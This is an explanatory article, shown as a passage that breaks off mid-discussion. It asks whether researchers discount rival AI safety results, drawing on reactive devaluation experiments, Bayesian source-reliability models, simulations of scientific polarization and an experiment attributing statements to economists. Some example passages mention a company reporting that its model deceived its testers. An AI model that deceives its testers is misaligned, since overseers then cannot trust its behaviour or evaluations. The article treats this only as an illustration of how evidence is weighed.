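# Do researchers and AI companies discount safety results from their rivals?

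## What does it mean to discount a rival's result?

AI safety is the study of whether artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, and how to prevent it. Its findings appear in papers, technical reports and test scores. A *safety result* is any published finding about whether an AI system is dangerous or whether a method makes it less so. One result might be that a chatbot gives usable help to someone planning a cyberattack, another that a new training method makes a model lie less often. Few of the people who rely on safety results can repeat the work themselves, so they decide how far to believe a result based partly on who published it.

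*Discounting* a result means giving it less weight because of who produced it. This is *warranted* when an impartial reader with the same information would do the same. For example, a company that tests its own product has a reason to report good news, so an impartial reader would give its report less weight too. *Motivated* discounting depends on the reader's own side or interests rather than the source's record of accuracy. Telling the two apart requires a standard for how much caution an interested source deserves, which the definition of discounting does not provide.

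### Who publishes safety results, and who their rivals are

Safety results come from companies, university groups, non-profit organisations and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The companies publish less than their prominence suggests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of work by the leading developers, found 80 papers. It could not count unpublished work, and it notes that companies have a commercial reason to withhold safety methods, since competitors can use what they publish. Competition therefore reduces the number of results available for anyone to discount. Universities publish far more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 3,578 academic papers on generative AI between 2020 and March 2025, against 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic after adjusting for shared authorship. Researchers move constantly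 between universities and company laboratories, so these groups of publishers are not sharply separate.

A *rival* is a source whose success would harm the reader's own side. In *commercial rivalry*, companies compete for customers, investors and staff, as two chatbot makers do. In *ideological rivalry*, groups oppose each other over which theories, values or priorities are right.

The ideological division that matters most here is between people who worry about catastrophe from future AI and people who stress the harm that AI does now. Researchers usually call the two camps "AI safety" and "AI ethics", though both publish safety results in the sense defined above. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the safety camp to safety engineering and to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the risk that a very capable AI might destroy humanity. The ethics camp came out of older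 studies of how algorithms affect society, and grew when deployed systems began to do documented harm. Another group doubts the catastrophic risk altogether. It overlaps with the ethics camp but is distinct from it, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the label "AI capability deniers" as an example of how hostile writers lump this group and the ethics camp together.

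*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes an objection that each camp makes to the other. The ethics camp's "distraction argument" is that attention to improbable disasters draws talent, money and public concern away from people whom AI is already hurting. The safety camp's "scoping argument" is that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build anything from. The distraction argument is partly about funding, so ideological rivals also compete for scarce resources, which makes ideological rivalry harder to separate from commercial rivalry in practice than in theory.

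Safety and ethics researchers form two camps, though many people work in both. Roytburg and Miller looked at who had written with whom on 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between camps. But the study also classed 51% of those researchers as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. Co-authorship is at best indirect evidence about discounting, since a scientist may write only with like-minded colleagues and still read everyone else fairly.

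Open hostility in print is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers and used a language model to classify the 3,536 with available full text by how they dealt with the other camp. The model placed only 32, under 1%, in the category of "radical confrontation", meaning active efforts to discredit the other side. Papers from the ethics camp were more prone to it. The model classed 95.4% as "disengagement", but a paper could get the lowest engagement score just by never mentioning the other field, and a paper on a narrow technical problem normally wouldn't mention it. This silence could reflect contempt, ignorance or irrelevance. Finding out whether rivals discount each other's results requires studying readers who have those results in front of them.

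### Reactive devaluation

Psychologists began to study that situation in negotiations, well before AI safety existed as a field. Late in the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic cuts in the nuclear weapons of both superpowers. They described the same plan each time but attributed it to different people. When they attributed it to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of the pedestrians thought it favourable to the United States or even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

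Ross and Stillinger reported these percentages in 1991 and named the effect *reactive devaluation*, meaning that people rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Ross's 1995 chapter, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, is devoted to the effect.

The unnamed analysts are the most useful part of the design because they provide a baseline. Without them, we couldn't tell whether the 46-point gap between Reagan and Gorbachev arose because Americans marked the Soviet plan down or the American plan up. Compared with the analysts, Reagan's name added about 10 points and Gorbachev's subtracted about 36, so most of the gap was a penalty on the adversary. A study of AI safety results needs a similar baseline. Otherwise, a researcher who overrates her own laboratory but is fair to everyone else would appear to discount rivals.

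Some of the 36-point penalty was probably warranted rather than prejudiced, though the experiment cannot show how much. The pedestrians had to judge whom the plan favoured, and who proposed it was evidence about that. Soviet leaders could be expected to propose cuts that suited the Soviet Union, so a passer-by who could not check the details might reasonably have grown more wary on hearing Gorbachev's name.

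Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same effect with a real document and people who had a great deal at stake. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians than when they believed it came from their own government. In another of their studies, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought the other side had produced it. Jewish "hawks", who oppose concessions, also thought a proposal relatively bad for their own people when it was attributed to a dovish Israeli government, while Jewish doves did not. This ideological rivalry within one nation is closer to the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics than anything in the arms experiment.

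Two differences limit how far these findings apply to AI research. First, the participants were members of the public or parties to a national conflict, whereas the typical reader of a safety result is a specialist who can inspect the methods. Second, the participants were judging offers. An offer can be good for one side and bad for the other, so it matters who made it, but the accuracy of a measurement of how often a model deceives its testers doesn't depend on who ran the test. Offers also lose some of their appeal merely by being made, which need not happen to a measurement when it is published. When Stanford University was deciding whether to sell its South African investments under apartheid, students valued a divestment plan more highly while it was hypothetical than after the university had announced it.

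### What "regardless of quality" could mean

People who suspect their rivals of unfairness rarely complain of a modest markdown. They complain that the other side would reject the work however good it was. The research on negotiation contains the same idea: Li, Chow and Cheung (2019), in *Reactive Devaluation as a Barrier Against Amicable Construction Dispute Settlement*, write that in extreme cases a party rejects a proposal "regardless of its quality and reasonableness". The phrase covers two different patterns, and a simple model separates them:

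rating = a + b(quality) + c(rival) + d(quality × rival)

Here *rating* is the score a reader gives a paper, and *quality* is how good the paper is by a measure that doesn't depend on the author's name, such as scores from judges who never saw the name. *Rival* is 1 if the paper carries a rival's name and 0 if it carries a neutral one. The number a is the rating of a paper with zero quality under a neutral name, and b is how much each point of quality adds to that rating. A rival's name changes the rating by c + d × quality. If d is zero, the change is the same for every paper. If d is negative, each point of quality adds less to the rating under a rival's name than under a neutral one.

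Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and ratings from 0 to 100, with a = 20 and b = 6. One reader applies a *fixed penalty* to a rival's work, with c = −18 and d = 0. Another *ignores quality* in a rival's work and rates all of it 32, because d = −6 cancels b and c = 12 is added to a.

| Quality of the paper | Neutral name | Rival's name, fixed penalty | Rival's name, quality ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
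| 2 (weak) | 32 | 14 | 32 |
| 5 (middling) | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 (strong) | 68 | 50 | 32 |

The reader with the fixed penalty is unfair but can still tell good work from bad. A rival can win this reader over with better work, since three extra points of quality, worth 6 points each, make up for the 18-point penalty. The reader who ignores quality gives a rival no credit for better work, so the strongest papers lose the most, 36 points in the example, and the weak paper loses none. Only this reader rejects good work "regardless of quality" in the full sense. This is the more worrying case for AI safety, because a company with solid evidence of a danger could not get its competitors to take it seriously by strengthening the evidence.

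The average loss is still 18 points for both readers, and they give the middling paper identical ratings. An experiment therefore can't distinguish them if it shows people a single paper under different names, or if it uses several papers but reports only the average penalty. It has to vary the quality as well as the name and check whether the gap between the names' ratings widens as quality rises. With two levels of quality, measuring the change in the penalty as precisely as the penalty itself takes about four times as many readers. Stillinger and her colleagues described one plan, so their 44% shows that the adversary's name lowered the rating, but it can't show that people had stopped considering the plan's merits.

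Real readers may well fall in between, with d below zero but not far enough below to cancel b. A negative d doesn't prove bad faith, because the model describes only the pattern of discounting and not the motive. If a reader suspects that a source can make poor work look good, for example by leaving out failed tests, then the apparent quality of its papers is weaker evidence for her, and an impartial reader would also give it less weight.

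### Two effects that look like discounting

People also discount findings whose conclusions they dislike, whoever the author is. Li and colleagues trace this *conclusion effect* to a 1979 paper by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, and summarise it as a habit of attending to information that supports one's view and dismissing what contradicts it. It is easy to confuse with a *source effect*, in which people discount a finding because of who published it, since rivals tend to publish the conclusions one dislikes. Suppose a researcher who thinks talk of scheming machines is hype reads a company's report that its model deceived the people testing it, and is unimpressed. She may distrust the company, but if she would have been just as unimpressed by the same report from a university she admires, the company's name had nothing to do with it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has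 to pair each name with each conclusion, which makes four versions of the report, and compare reactions when only the name differs.

Prestige works against discounting, because readers may defer to a famous institution and the most important rivals in AI are famous. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that, controlling for topic, an academic paper had at most a 1% to 2% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, while a corporate paper had up to a 9% chance. Deference could explain some or all of this gap, but company researchers may also write better papers or work on systems that outsiders cannot study.

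If a *prestige effect* does exist, it can hide discounting or exaggerate it. For example, the middling paper from the table scores 50 under an obscure neutral name. If fame adds 10 points and a rival's name subtracts 18, the paper scores 42 from a famous rival and 32 from an obscure one. Comparing the famous rival with the obscure neutral group makes the penalty look like 8 points. Comparing the obscure rival with a famous neutral institution, which scores 60, makes it look like 28. Only a comparison between a rival and a neutral source of equal prestige gives the true figure of 18.

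The cleanest evidence would come from a *source-attribution experiment*, in which people judge identical content under randomly assigned author or institution names. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI safety result this way. Researchers have run such experiments in economics, medicine, psychology and politics, and how far their findings carry over depends on whom they tested. Other evidence comes from records of peer review and citation, and from *adversarial collaborations*, which opponents design together after agreeing what each outcome would mean. Surveys, reaction-time tests and games with real money measure how much groups dislike each other, but people can dislike a group without thinking less of its data. The evidence from AI is mostly case histories, such as the dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In a case history, it is hard to separate the effects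 of the source, the conclusion and the prestige.

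## When is it reasonable to trust a rival's result less?

A reader who can't rerun a rival's experiment can still estimate how likely it is that the rival did the work properly, and what the rival would have published if it hadn't. The reader can then use Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how much discounting is warranted. Any discounting beyond that needs another explanation.

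### What a report from a doubtful source is worth

Suppose a company reports that its new training method makes a model lie less often. Let H be the claim that the method works, and E the company's report of success. The report's strength as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, P(E|H) / P(E|not H), which is the probability of such a report if the method works divided by its probability if the method doesn't work. The reader multiplies her odds on H by this ratio. A ratio of 8 turns even odds into 8 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

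Suppose also that a proper test comes out positive 80% of the time when a method works and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the reader is certain that the company ran such a test and reported it honestly, the ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8. If she isn't certain, let r be the probability that the source is reliable in this sense, and suppose that an unreliable source reports success with probability q whether or not the method works. The ratio is then

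likelihood ratio = [r × P(E|H) + (1 − r) × q] / [r × P(E|not H) + (1 − r) × q]

If q = 0.9, an unreliable company would announce success nine times out of ten. The ratio is then 8 at r = 1, 4.5 at r = 0.9 and 1.7 at r = 0.5. A reader who started at even odds would become 89%, 82% or 63% confident, respectively, that the method works.

Even a little doubt about the source makes a report much weaker evidence. If r = 0.9, there is a one-in-ten chance that the source is unreliable. The top of the fraction barely changes, going from 0.80 to 0.81, but the bottom, which is the chance of hearing about a success that never happened, rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The fraction therefore falls from 8 to 4.5, and the report loses almost half its value as evidence.

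Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, analyse a simpler version of this model in which a reliable source is never wrong. In that version, the likelihood ratio of a positive report cannot exceed 1 + r/[(1 − r)q], which is about 2.1 for a reader with r = 0.5 and q = 0.9. If the company switched to a test that detected 95% of working methods and passed only 1% of useless ones, the ratio would rise from 8 to 95 for a fully trusting reader, but only from 1.7 to 2.0 for the reader at r = 0.5. She can reason correctly and still give little weight to the quality of the company's work. The company would persuade her more by raising r, for instance by letting outsiders rerun the test, than by improving the test.

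This calculation takes r and q as given, but a reader can choose them unfairly. If two laboratories have equally good records and she sets r at 0.9 for the one she likes and 0.5 for its rival, she is engaging in motivated discounting, even if the rest of her arithmetic is correct.

### Findings against interest

Now suppose the same company reports that its method failed. A proper test gives a negative result 90% of the time when a method doesn't work and 20% of the time when it does. We assume an unreliable company would admit failure only 10% of the time. The table compares the strength of the two reports.

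| Probability that the source is reliable (r) | Report of success: ratio in favour of the method | Report of failure: ratio against the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

If the reader trusts the company completely, the report of success is stronger evidence than the report of failure. If she trusts it only halfway, the report of failure is about twice as strong. An unreliable company would seldom publish such a report, so it probably came from a genuine test. A finding against the source's own interest therefore deserves less of a discount, even from a reader who has a low opinion of the source.

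An impartial reader therefore discounts some of a rival's results more than others. If a company reports a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model, q is high, because an unreliable company would be glad to report one. A report that the competitor's model is safe has a low q and deserves nearly full weight. A reader who dismisses both reports is judging only by the company's name, unless she thinks the company almost never does honest work.

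It can be hard to tell what counts as "against interest" in AI. When a company reports that its own model deceived its testers, some readers may see an embarrassing admission. A reader who thinks that alarming reports attract investors, or make the company's products look powerful, will set q high and discount the report heavily. Two unbiased readers who agree about the company's honesty can therefore reach very different views of the same paper because they disagree about what the company stands to gain.

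### How far do interested sources lean?

How much to discount a rival's result depends on how often sources with a stake in the outcome distort their results. The longest record on commercial interest comes from medicine. In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference.

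Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them. A sponsor can get a favourable result without inventing data, by choosing the dose of the competing drug or the outcome to emphasise. Physicians know this, and experiments show that they trust company-funded trials less.

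An AI company that tests its own model has a similar interest in the outcome, but the 27% figure doesn't apply to AI. Regulators oversee drug trials, which follow protocols fixed in advance. AI companies that choose their own tests and decide which ones to publish have more freedom to skew the results in their favor, but that doesn't show how much they use it.

The best evidence on ideological interest comes from an experiment on social scientists. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed the work of 158 researchers in 71 teams, who were all given the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before working with the data, each researcher had rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team first reproduced a published study that had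 found no effect, then extended the analysis as it chose. The teams produced 1,253 estimates in total.

Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half their members had answered 5 or 6, nine as anti-immigration because at least one member had answered 1 or 2, and the other 31 as moderate. The average estimate of immigration's effect on support for welfare was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that immigration increases support. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams.

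The two raw averages differ by only 0.033, but the gap grows to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, once Borjas and Breznau adjust for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and statistical skill. With that adjusted gap, switching from an anti-immigration team to a pro-immigration one moves the expected estimate from the 16th percentile of all results to the 63rd. The absolute size of the effects is less clear. The 2026 paper describes the numbers as the effect of a one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, whereas an earlier version, Borjas and Breznau (2024), *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, at one point describes them as the effect of a ten-point rise. The comparison between teams is the same under both descriptions.

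The lean came from ordinary decisions about method, such as whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the yearly flow of arrivals, and whether to include every country in the survey. Five such choices together account for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that produced the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the most positive. Nobody recorded which analyses the teams tried and dropped, so the experiment can't show whether anyone went looking for an answer they liked. Borjas and Breznau suggest the milder possibility that researchers stop searching once they reach a result that makes a good story.

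Other participants also graded each team's research design from a description of the method, without knowing whose it was or seeing the results. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. This suggests that people can spot some partisan research by looking at the method, which would give readers an alternative to discounting results because of who produced them. But the graders may simply have favoured conventional designs. Designs close to the published study tended to reproduce its finding of no effect, and an unusual design isn't necessarily worse.

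Researchers disagree seriously about whether the ideological effect exists. Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke, who ran the experiment, had concluded from the same data in 2022 that researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation in results. Their regression included both the teams' views and the teams' choices of method. Borjas and Breznau object that if ideology affects results through the choice of method, holding the method constant removes that effect. They are right, but their own result depends on controlling for discipline, without which the gap is small. They ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of ideology, at the lenient 10% significance level, in 88% of them. The size of the effect remains uncertain because only nine teams were anti-immigration and political views could not be assigned at random.

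Even so, these were volunteers with little to gain, working on a question that someone else had set. If their politics affected their answers, there is little reason to expect AI researchers to be immune when they study whether their own side's fears are justified. Some caution is therefore warranted about results from a rival camp, and also about results from the reader's own. A reader who treats her own side's slanted results as neutral will conclude that an honest rival is biased for getting different ones.

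### Why caution and bias can look the same

Two readers might both start at even odds on whether the company's method works. One is unbiased and thinks the company is reliable with probability 0.5, so the report of success has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 for her. The other thinks it is reliable with probability 0.9, which should give a ratio of 4.5, but she dislikes the conclusion and treats it as only 1.7. Both end up 63% confident that the method works, so an experimenter who saw only their reactions could not tell which one was biased.

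This is an *identification problem*, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, raised it against a large body of research in psychology and political science, where many classic studies had concluded that people resist information that conflicts with their views. Using a mathematical model that covers both Bayesian and biased learners, they identified conditions under which the same behaviour is consistent with Bayesian learning, even when two groups see the same evidence and move further apart in their views.

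In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand extended the criticism to experiments on politically motivated reasoning. Randomly varying whether a message suits Democrats or Republicans also varies how well it fits what each group already believes and how much each group trusts its source, so a difference in the groups' reactions doesn't establish a political motive. A source-attribution experiment on AI safety has the same problem. If papers randomly assigned a rival's name get lower ratings, the name caused the difference, but it may have done so because readers honestly judged the rival to be less reliable.

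Henderson and Gebharter show that honest differences in trust can move two people's opinions in opposite directions on the same evidence. In one of their examples, Alice starts out 75% confident in a claim and Bob 25%. They receive a report for the claim from one source and a report against it from another. Alice gives the first source a 0.6 probability of being reliable and the second 0.4, while Bob does the reverse. Both assume that an unreliable source reports in favour 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. After updating by Bayes' rule, Alice's confidence rises to about 87% and Bob's falls to about 20%. If they had agreed on how reliable each source was, their opinions would have moved in the same direction despite their different starting points.

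A disagreement about facts can in turn create a difference in trust. Now suppose Alice and Bob both consider a source reliable with probability 0.6, and it reports in favour of the claim. In Henderson and Gebharter's model, Alice's estimate of the source's reliability should rise to about 0.74, because it reported something she already thought likely. Bob's should fall to about 0.48, because he had reason to doubt the claim and the report is, to him, some evidence that the source makes mistakes. Two camps that start with only a factual disagreement can therefore come to regard each other as unreliable, even though their earlier beliefs justify each step.

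An experimenter can still narrow the possibilities by showing people more than one report. For example, the experimenter could also show the company's report of failure to the two readers who both gave its success a ratio of 1.7. The reader who honestly doubts the company should give that report a ratio of 3.3 against the method. The biased reader trusts the company and likes this result, so she should give it the full 4.3. The experimenter can also ask people beforehand how reliable they think each source is. Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang, who studied economists' reactions to famous names, devised three tests meant to separate honest updating from bias.

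None of these methods shows whether the reader's initial distrust was fair. Someone who believes a rival laboratory is careless purely because they are hostile to it will behave exactly like someone who learned this from the laboratory's retractions. To tell them apart, an experimenter must compare their estimates of the laboratory's reliability with its actual record, which takes years of replication to build.

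### How honest researchers can split into camps

Small differences in trust can divide a research community over time. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall asked whether such a split could arise among researchers who all want the truth and report honestly. They had in mind the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that patients need long treatment, but most disagree. Each side can read the other's studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

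Their simulated researchers choose between two actions, such as treatments A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time and that B is either slightly better or slightly worse, but nobody knows which. In fact, B is better. Each researcher starts with a random *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident she is that B is better. In each round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B on a fixed number of patients, and the rest use A, which teaches them nothing new. Everyone then sees all the results and updates their credence.

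If the researchers trust all data equally, they always end up agreeing, usually on B. Occasionally a run of unlucky results leads everyone to give up B, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

O'Connor and Weatherall then add mistrust. A researcher who isn't sure that a colleague's data are sound can't simply apply Bayes' rule, so she uses a generalisation of it by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

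new P(H) = P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not E) × P′(not E)

H is the claim that B is better, and E is the colleague's reported data. P′(E) is how confident she is, after hearing the report, that the data are real. The rule averages what she would believe if the data were real and what she would believe if they weren't, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is.

Her confidence in the data depends on how far the colleague's credence is from her own. If d is the distance between them, then

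P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

where P(E) is how likely she thought such data were beforehand, and m is a *mistrust multiplier* that sets how quickly trust falls as opinions diverge. Putting the second formula into the first gives a simpler one. As long as d × m is below 1,

new credence = (1 − d × m) × (credence under full trust) + (d × m) × (old credence)

She changes her belief less than she would if she fully trusted the result, and once d × m reaches 1, she doesn't change it at all.

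O'Connor and Weatherall give an example with two researchers whose credences that treatment B is better are 0.6 and 0.3. B succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better treatment and 40% if it is the worse one. The more optimistic researcher tries B on ten patients and sees seven successes. She fully trusts her own data, so her credence rises to 0.88. If her colleague also fully trusted it, his credence would rise from 0.3 to 0.68 and he would start using B. But the distance between their initial credences, d, is 0.3. With m = 2, d × m is 0.6, so his new credence is 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.45. It has moved in the right direction, but the gap between the two researchers has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so he will trust her next result less than this one.

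A colleague who began at 0.2 would fare worse. With full trust he would rise to 0.56, but with d × m at 0.8 he reaches only 0.27. The gap between them is now 0.61, which puts d × m above 1. Although he correctly took the first result as favourable to B, he will ignore everything else she reports unless her own confidence falls or a more moderate colleague moves him closer to her view.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model with groups of 2 to 20 researchers, values of m from 0 to 3, and many settings for the size of each study and the advantage of B. Half of all runs ended with lasting camps, 40% with everyone agreeing on B and 10% with everyone agreeing on A. Those shares depend on the settings they chose, but raising m consistently made lasting camps more common and left more researchers believing the wrong thing, because sceptics ignored data from the only people testing B. When m was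 1 or less, everyone kept some influence over everyone else and the group always agreed eventually, although at m = 1 it took two or three times as long as with full trust. In another version, where researchers treated data from a distant colleague as a reason to move their beliefs the opposite way, camps were slightly more common and false beliefs were usually more widespread.

The camps form even though every researcher sees all the data. It matters whether m is above 1, because then researchers whose opinions are far enough apart give each other's data no weight. We can't tell from the model whether AI researchers behave this way, and the Lyme dispute illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

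The researchers in the model also aren't fully rational, because their final opinions depend on the order in which they hear the evidence. Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.5 and m = 2 hears from two colleagues with credences of 0.6, one who had seven successes in ten and one who had three. The two results cancel out exactly, so her credence should return to 0.5. But if she hears the good result first, she ends at 0.52 and starts using B, while if she hears the bad result first, she ends at 0.33 and doesn't. This happens because the first result changes her credence, which changes how much she trusts the second colleague and therefore how much weight she gives the second result.

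This objection applies to any model in which trust depends on the current distance between opinions. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that their researchers' habit is understandable, not that it is perfectly rational. If someone keeps reaching conclusions that look wrong to you, it makes sense to wonder about their methods. But agreement with your own opinion is only as good a test of reliability as your opinion is. The impartial reader described earlier sets r before she sees the result and revises it by Bayes' rule, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect her final opinion.

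Mistrust is not always harmful. Everyone in this model reports honestly, so ignoring a colleague can only lose information. Real sources may not, and O'Connor and Weatherall point to the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. When Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a permanently biased source to a similar model, researchers did better if they could learn to give it less weight. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest looking for sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, rather than sources whose opinions differ from one's own. This takes more work, but it bases distrust on the evidence a source produces. It could still go wrong in a small field where most laboratories share the same bias.

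### When mistrust spreads to unrelated questions

In practice people also judge a source by its views on other subjects. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the model to researchers who study two unrelated questions at once. Each researcher now has two credences, which fix her position on a square, and mistrust depends on the straight-line distance between two people's positions:

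d = √[(difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²]

Suppose two researchers agree exactly about whether a certain test detects deception in AI models, but have credences of 0.9 and 0.2 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The distance between them is zero if only the first question counts, so each would fully accept the other's data. The distance rises to 0.7 when both questions count. With m = 2, d × m is then 1.4, so they ignore each other's data even on the test, which they agree about.

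In one set of simulations, half the researchers began certain that a claim was true and the other half certain that it was false. They then took up a second, unrelated question with random opinions. When they disagreed about the second question, they tended to divide into the same two camps, though which camp took which side varied by chance from run to run. Weatherall and O'Connor note that the fixed first belief could equally represent membership of a political party or some other group. The model would then describe people who come to disagree with outsiders about facts because they distrust them.

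The same pattern appeared in a model where researchers formed opinions on two or three questions at once. Their opinions were more strongly linked than if trust on each question had depended on that question alone. At high levels of mistrust, the researchers split into more than two camps, each with its own set of beliefs. As in the simpler model, more mistrust generally led to fewer true beliefs.

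If something similar happens in AI research, a person's view of catastrophic risk could predict her view of some narrow technical finding even though neither bears on the other. That correlation wouldn't show that anyone had reasoned from self-interest or group loyalty, because it also appears among the simulated researchers, who have neither. It wouldn't justify the discounting either, because a laboratory's opinion about catastrophe often isn't evidence of how well it runs this kind of test.

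The result also depends on how people combine their agreements and disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor assume that disagreement on any question adds to mistrust. If people instead based their trust on the question they agreed on most closely, each new question would give opponents another chance to find common ground, and considering more questions could bring them closer to the truth.

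## Do researchers judge the same claim differently under a rival's name?

O'Connor and Weatherall programmed their simulated researchers to distrust colleagues with distant opinions. To test whether real researchers do the same, an experimenter has to show them identical content under different names. Javdani and Chang (2019) did this in *Who Said or What Said?* with economists, who have an ideological rivalry. Mainstream economists explain the economy mostly through mathematical models of individuals making rational choices in markets. Heterodox economists, such as Marxists and post-Keynesians, reject much of that approach and complain that the mainstream shuts them out.

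### The economists' experiment

Between October 2017 and April 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries completed an online survey. About 92% were academics with a doctorate in economics. They read the same 15 statements in the same order, rated their agreement with each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and said how confident they were in each rating. The statements came from prominent scholars, and most of the statements criticised some part of mainstream economics. One was that economics had made little progress in closing its gender gap, and another was that property laws had fostered inequality.

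Only the name attached to each statement varied. Some participants saw a mainstream name and others saw a less mainstream one, along with a short description of the person. Participants who saw names got a new random choice for every statement, and a third group saw no names. The pairs included Adam Smith and Karl Marx, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Engels, and the former Harvard president Larry Summers and the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. One name in each pair was false, though fewer than a dozen people wrote in to point out a mistake.

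Average agreement was 3.6 under a mainstream name. It was 0.26 points (0.22 standard deviations) lower under a less mainstream name and 0.41 points (0.35 standard deviations) lower with no name. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. The percentages in the table come from a statistical model that Javdani and Chang fitted to the ratings.

| Response | Mainstream name | Less mainstream name | No name |
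|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 61.5% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Neutral | 16.6% | 18.7% | 19.5% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 21.8% | 29.0% | 34.0% |

Removing the name lowered agreement with all 15 statements, and changing it lowered agreement with 12. Changing the name lowered agreement most, by about half a standard deviation, for the claim that mainstream economics uses mathematics to hide its ideological bias.

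Javdani and Chang suggest that the names in each of the three exceptional pairs were too close in ideology to provoke a reaction. That is plausible for Dani Rodrik and Paul Krugman, who are both mainstream economists, but less so for Friedrich Hayek, a free-market economist, and Sigmund Freud. The statement credited to Hayek or Freud was about non-rational impulses in human reasoning, and economists may have thought that Freud, as the founder of psychoanalysis, was knowledgeable about the subject.

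At the end of the survey, 82% of participants said people should reject an argument only because of its substance. The other 18% said the author's views should count as well. The two groups reacted almost equally to a less mainstream name, with falls of 0.22 and 0.20. Asking AI researchers whether they read their rivals fairly would therefore probably reveal little about whether they do.

The participants may not represent economists in general. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the analysis leaves out 863 who quit before the end. But the study assigned the names at random, so the names very likely caused the differences among those who finished.

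### Three tests for bias

Economists might honestly consider Smith more reliable than Marx, so Javdani and Chang devised three tests to tell honest updating from bias.

The first test used economists' confidence in their ratings. If they agree more with statements under mainstream names because they think those people are reliable, they should also be more confident in those ratings. But average confidence moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations when the name was changed and by 0.02 when it was removed. Javdani and Chang count this as evidence against this explanation.

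However, a biased reader who overrates mainstream economists also believes that they are reliable, so she should feel surer too. Bias therefore explains the result no better than honesty does. A reliable source also doesn't always make an honest reader more confident. Suppose an economist thinks a statement has a 30% chance of being right, and the name attached to it doubles the odds. She moves to 46%, which leaves her close to undecided. A colleague who started at 60% moves to 75% and is surer than before. Over thousands of ratings, such changes in confidence could cancel out.

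The second test compared experts with non-experts. Honest updating predicts a smaller effect among experts, because people who know a subject well should rely less on the name. Javdani and Chang classed participants as experts on a statement if it fell within their area of research. A less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.23 standard deviations among experts and 0.21 among non-experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the name lowered agreement by 0.34 standard deviations in both groups.

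This is some evidence against the simplest kind of honest updating. But a specialist who has read an economist's work learns more from seeing that name than an outsider does, which could offset the specialist's greater knowledge of the subject. The bias hypothesis's prediction is also loose, since Javdani and Chang say bias could produce a similar or larger effect among experts.

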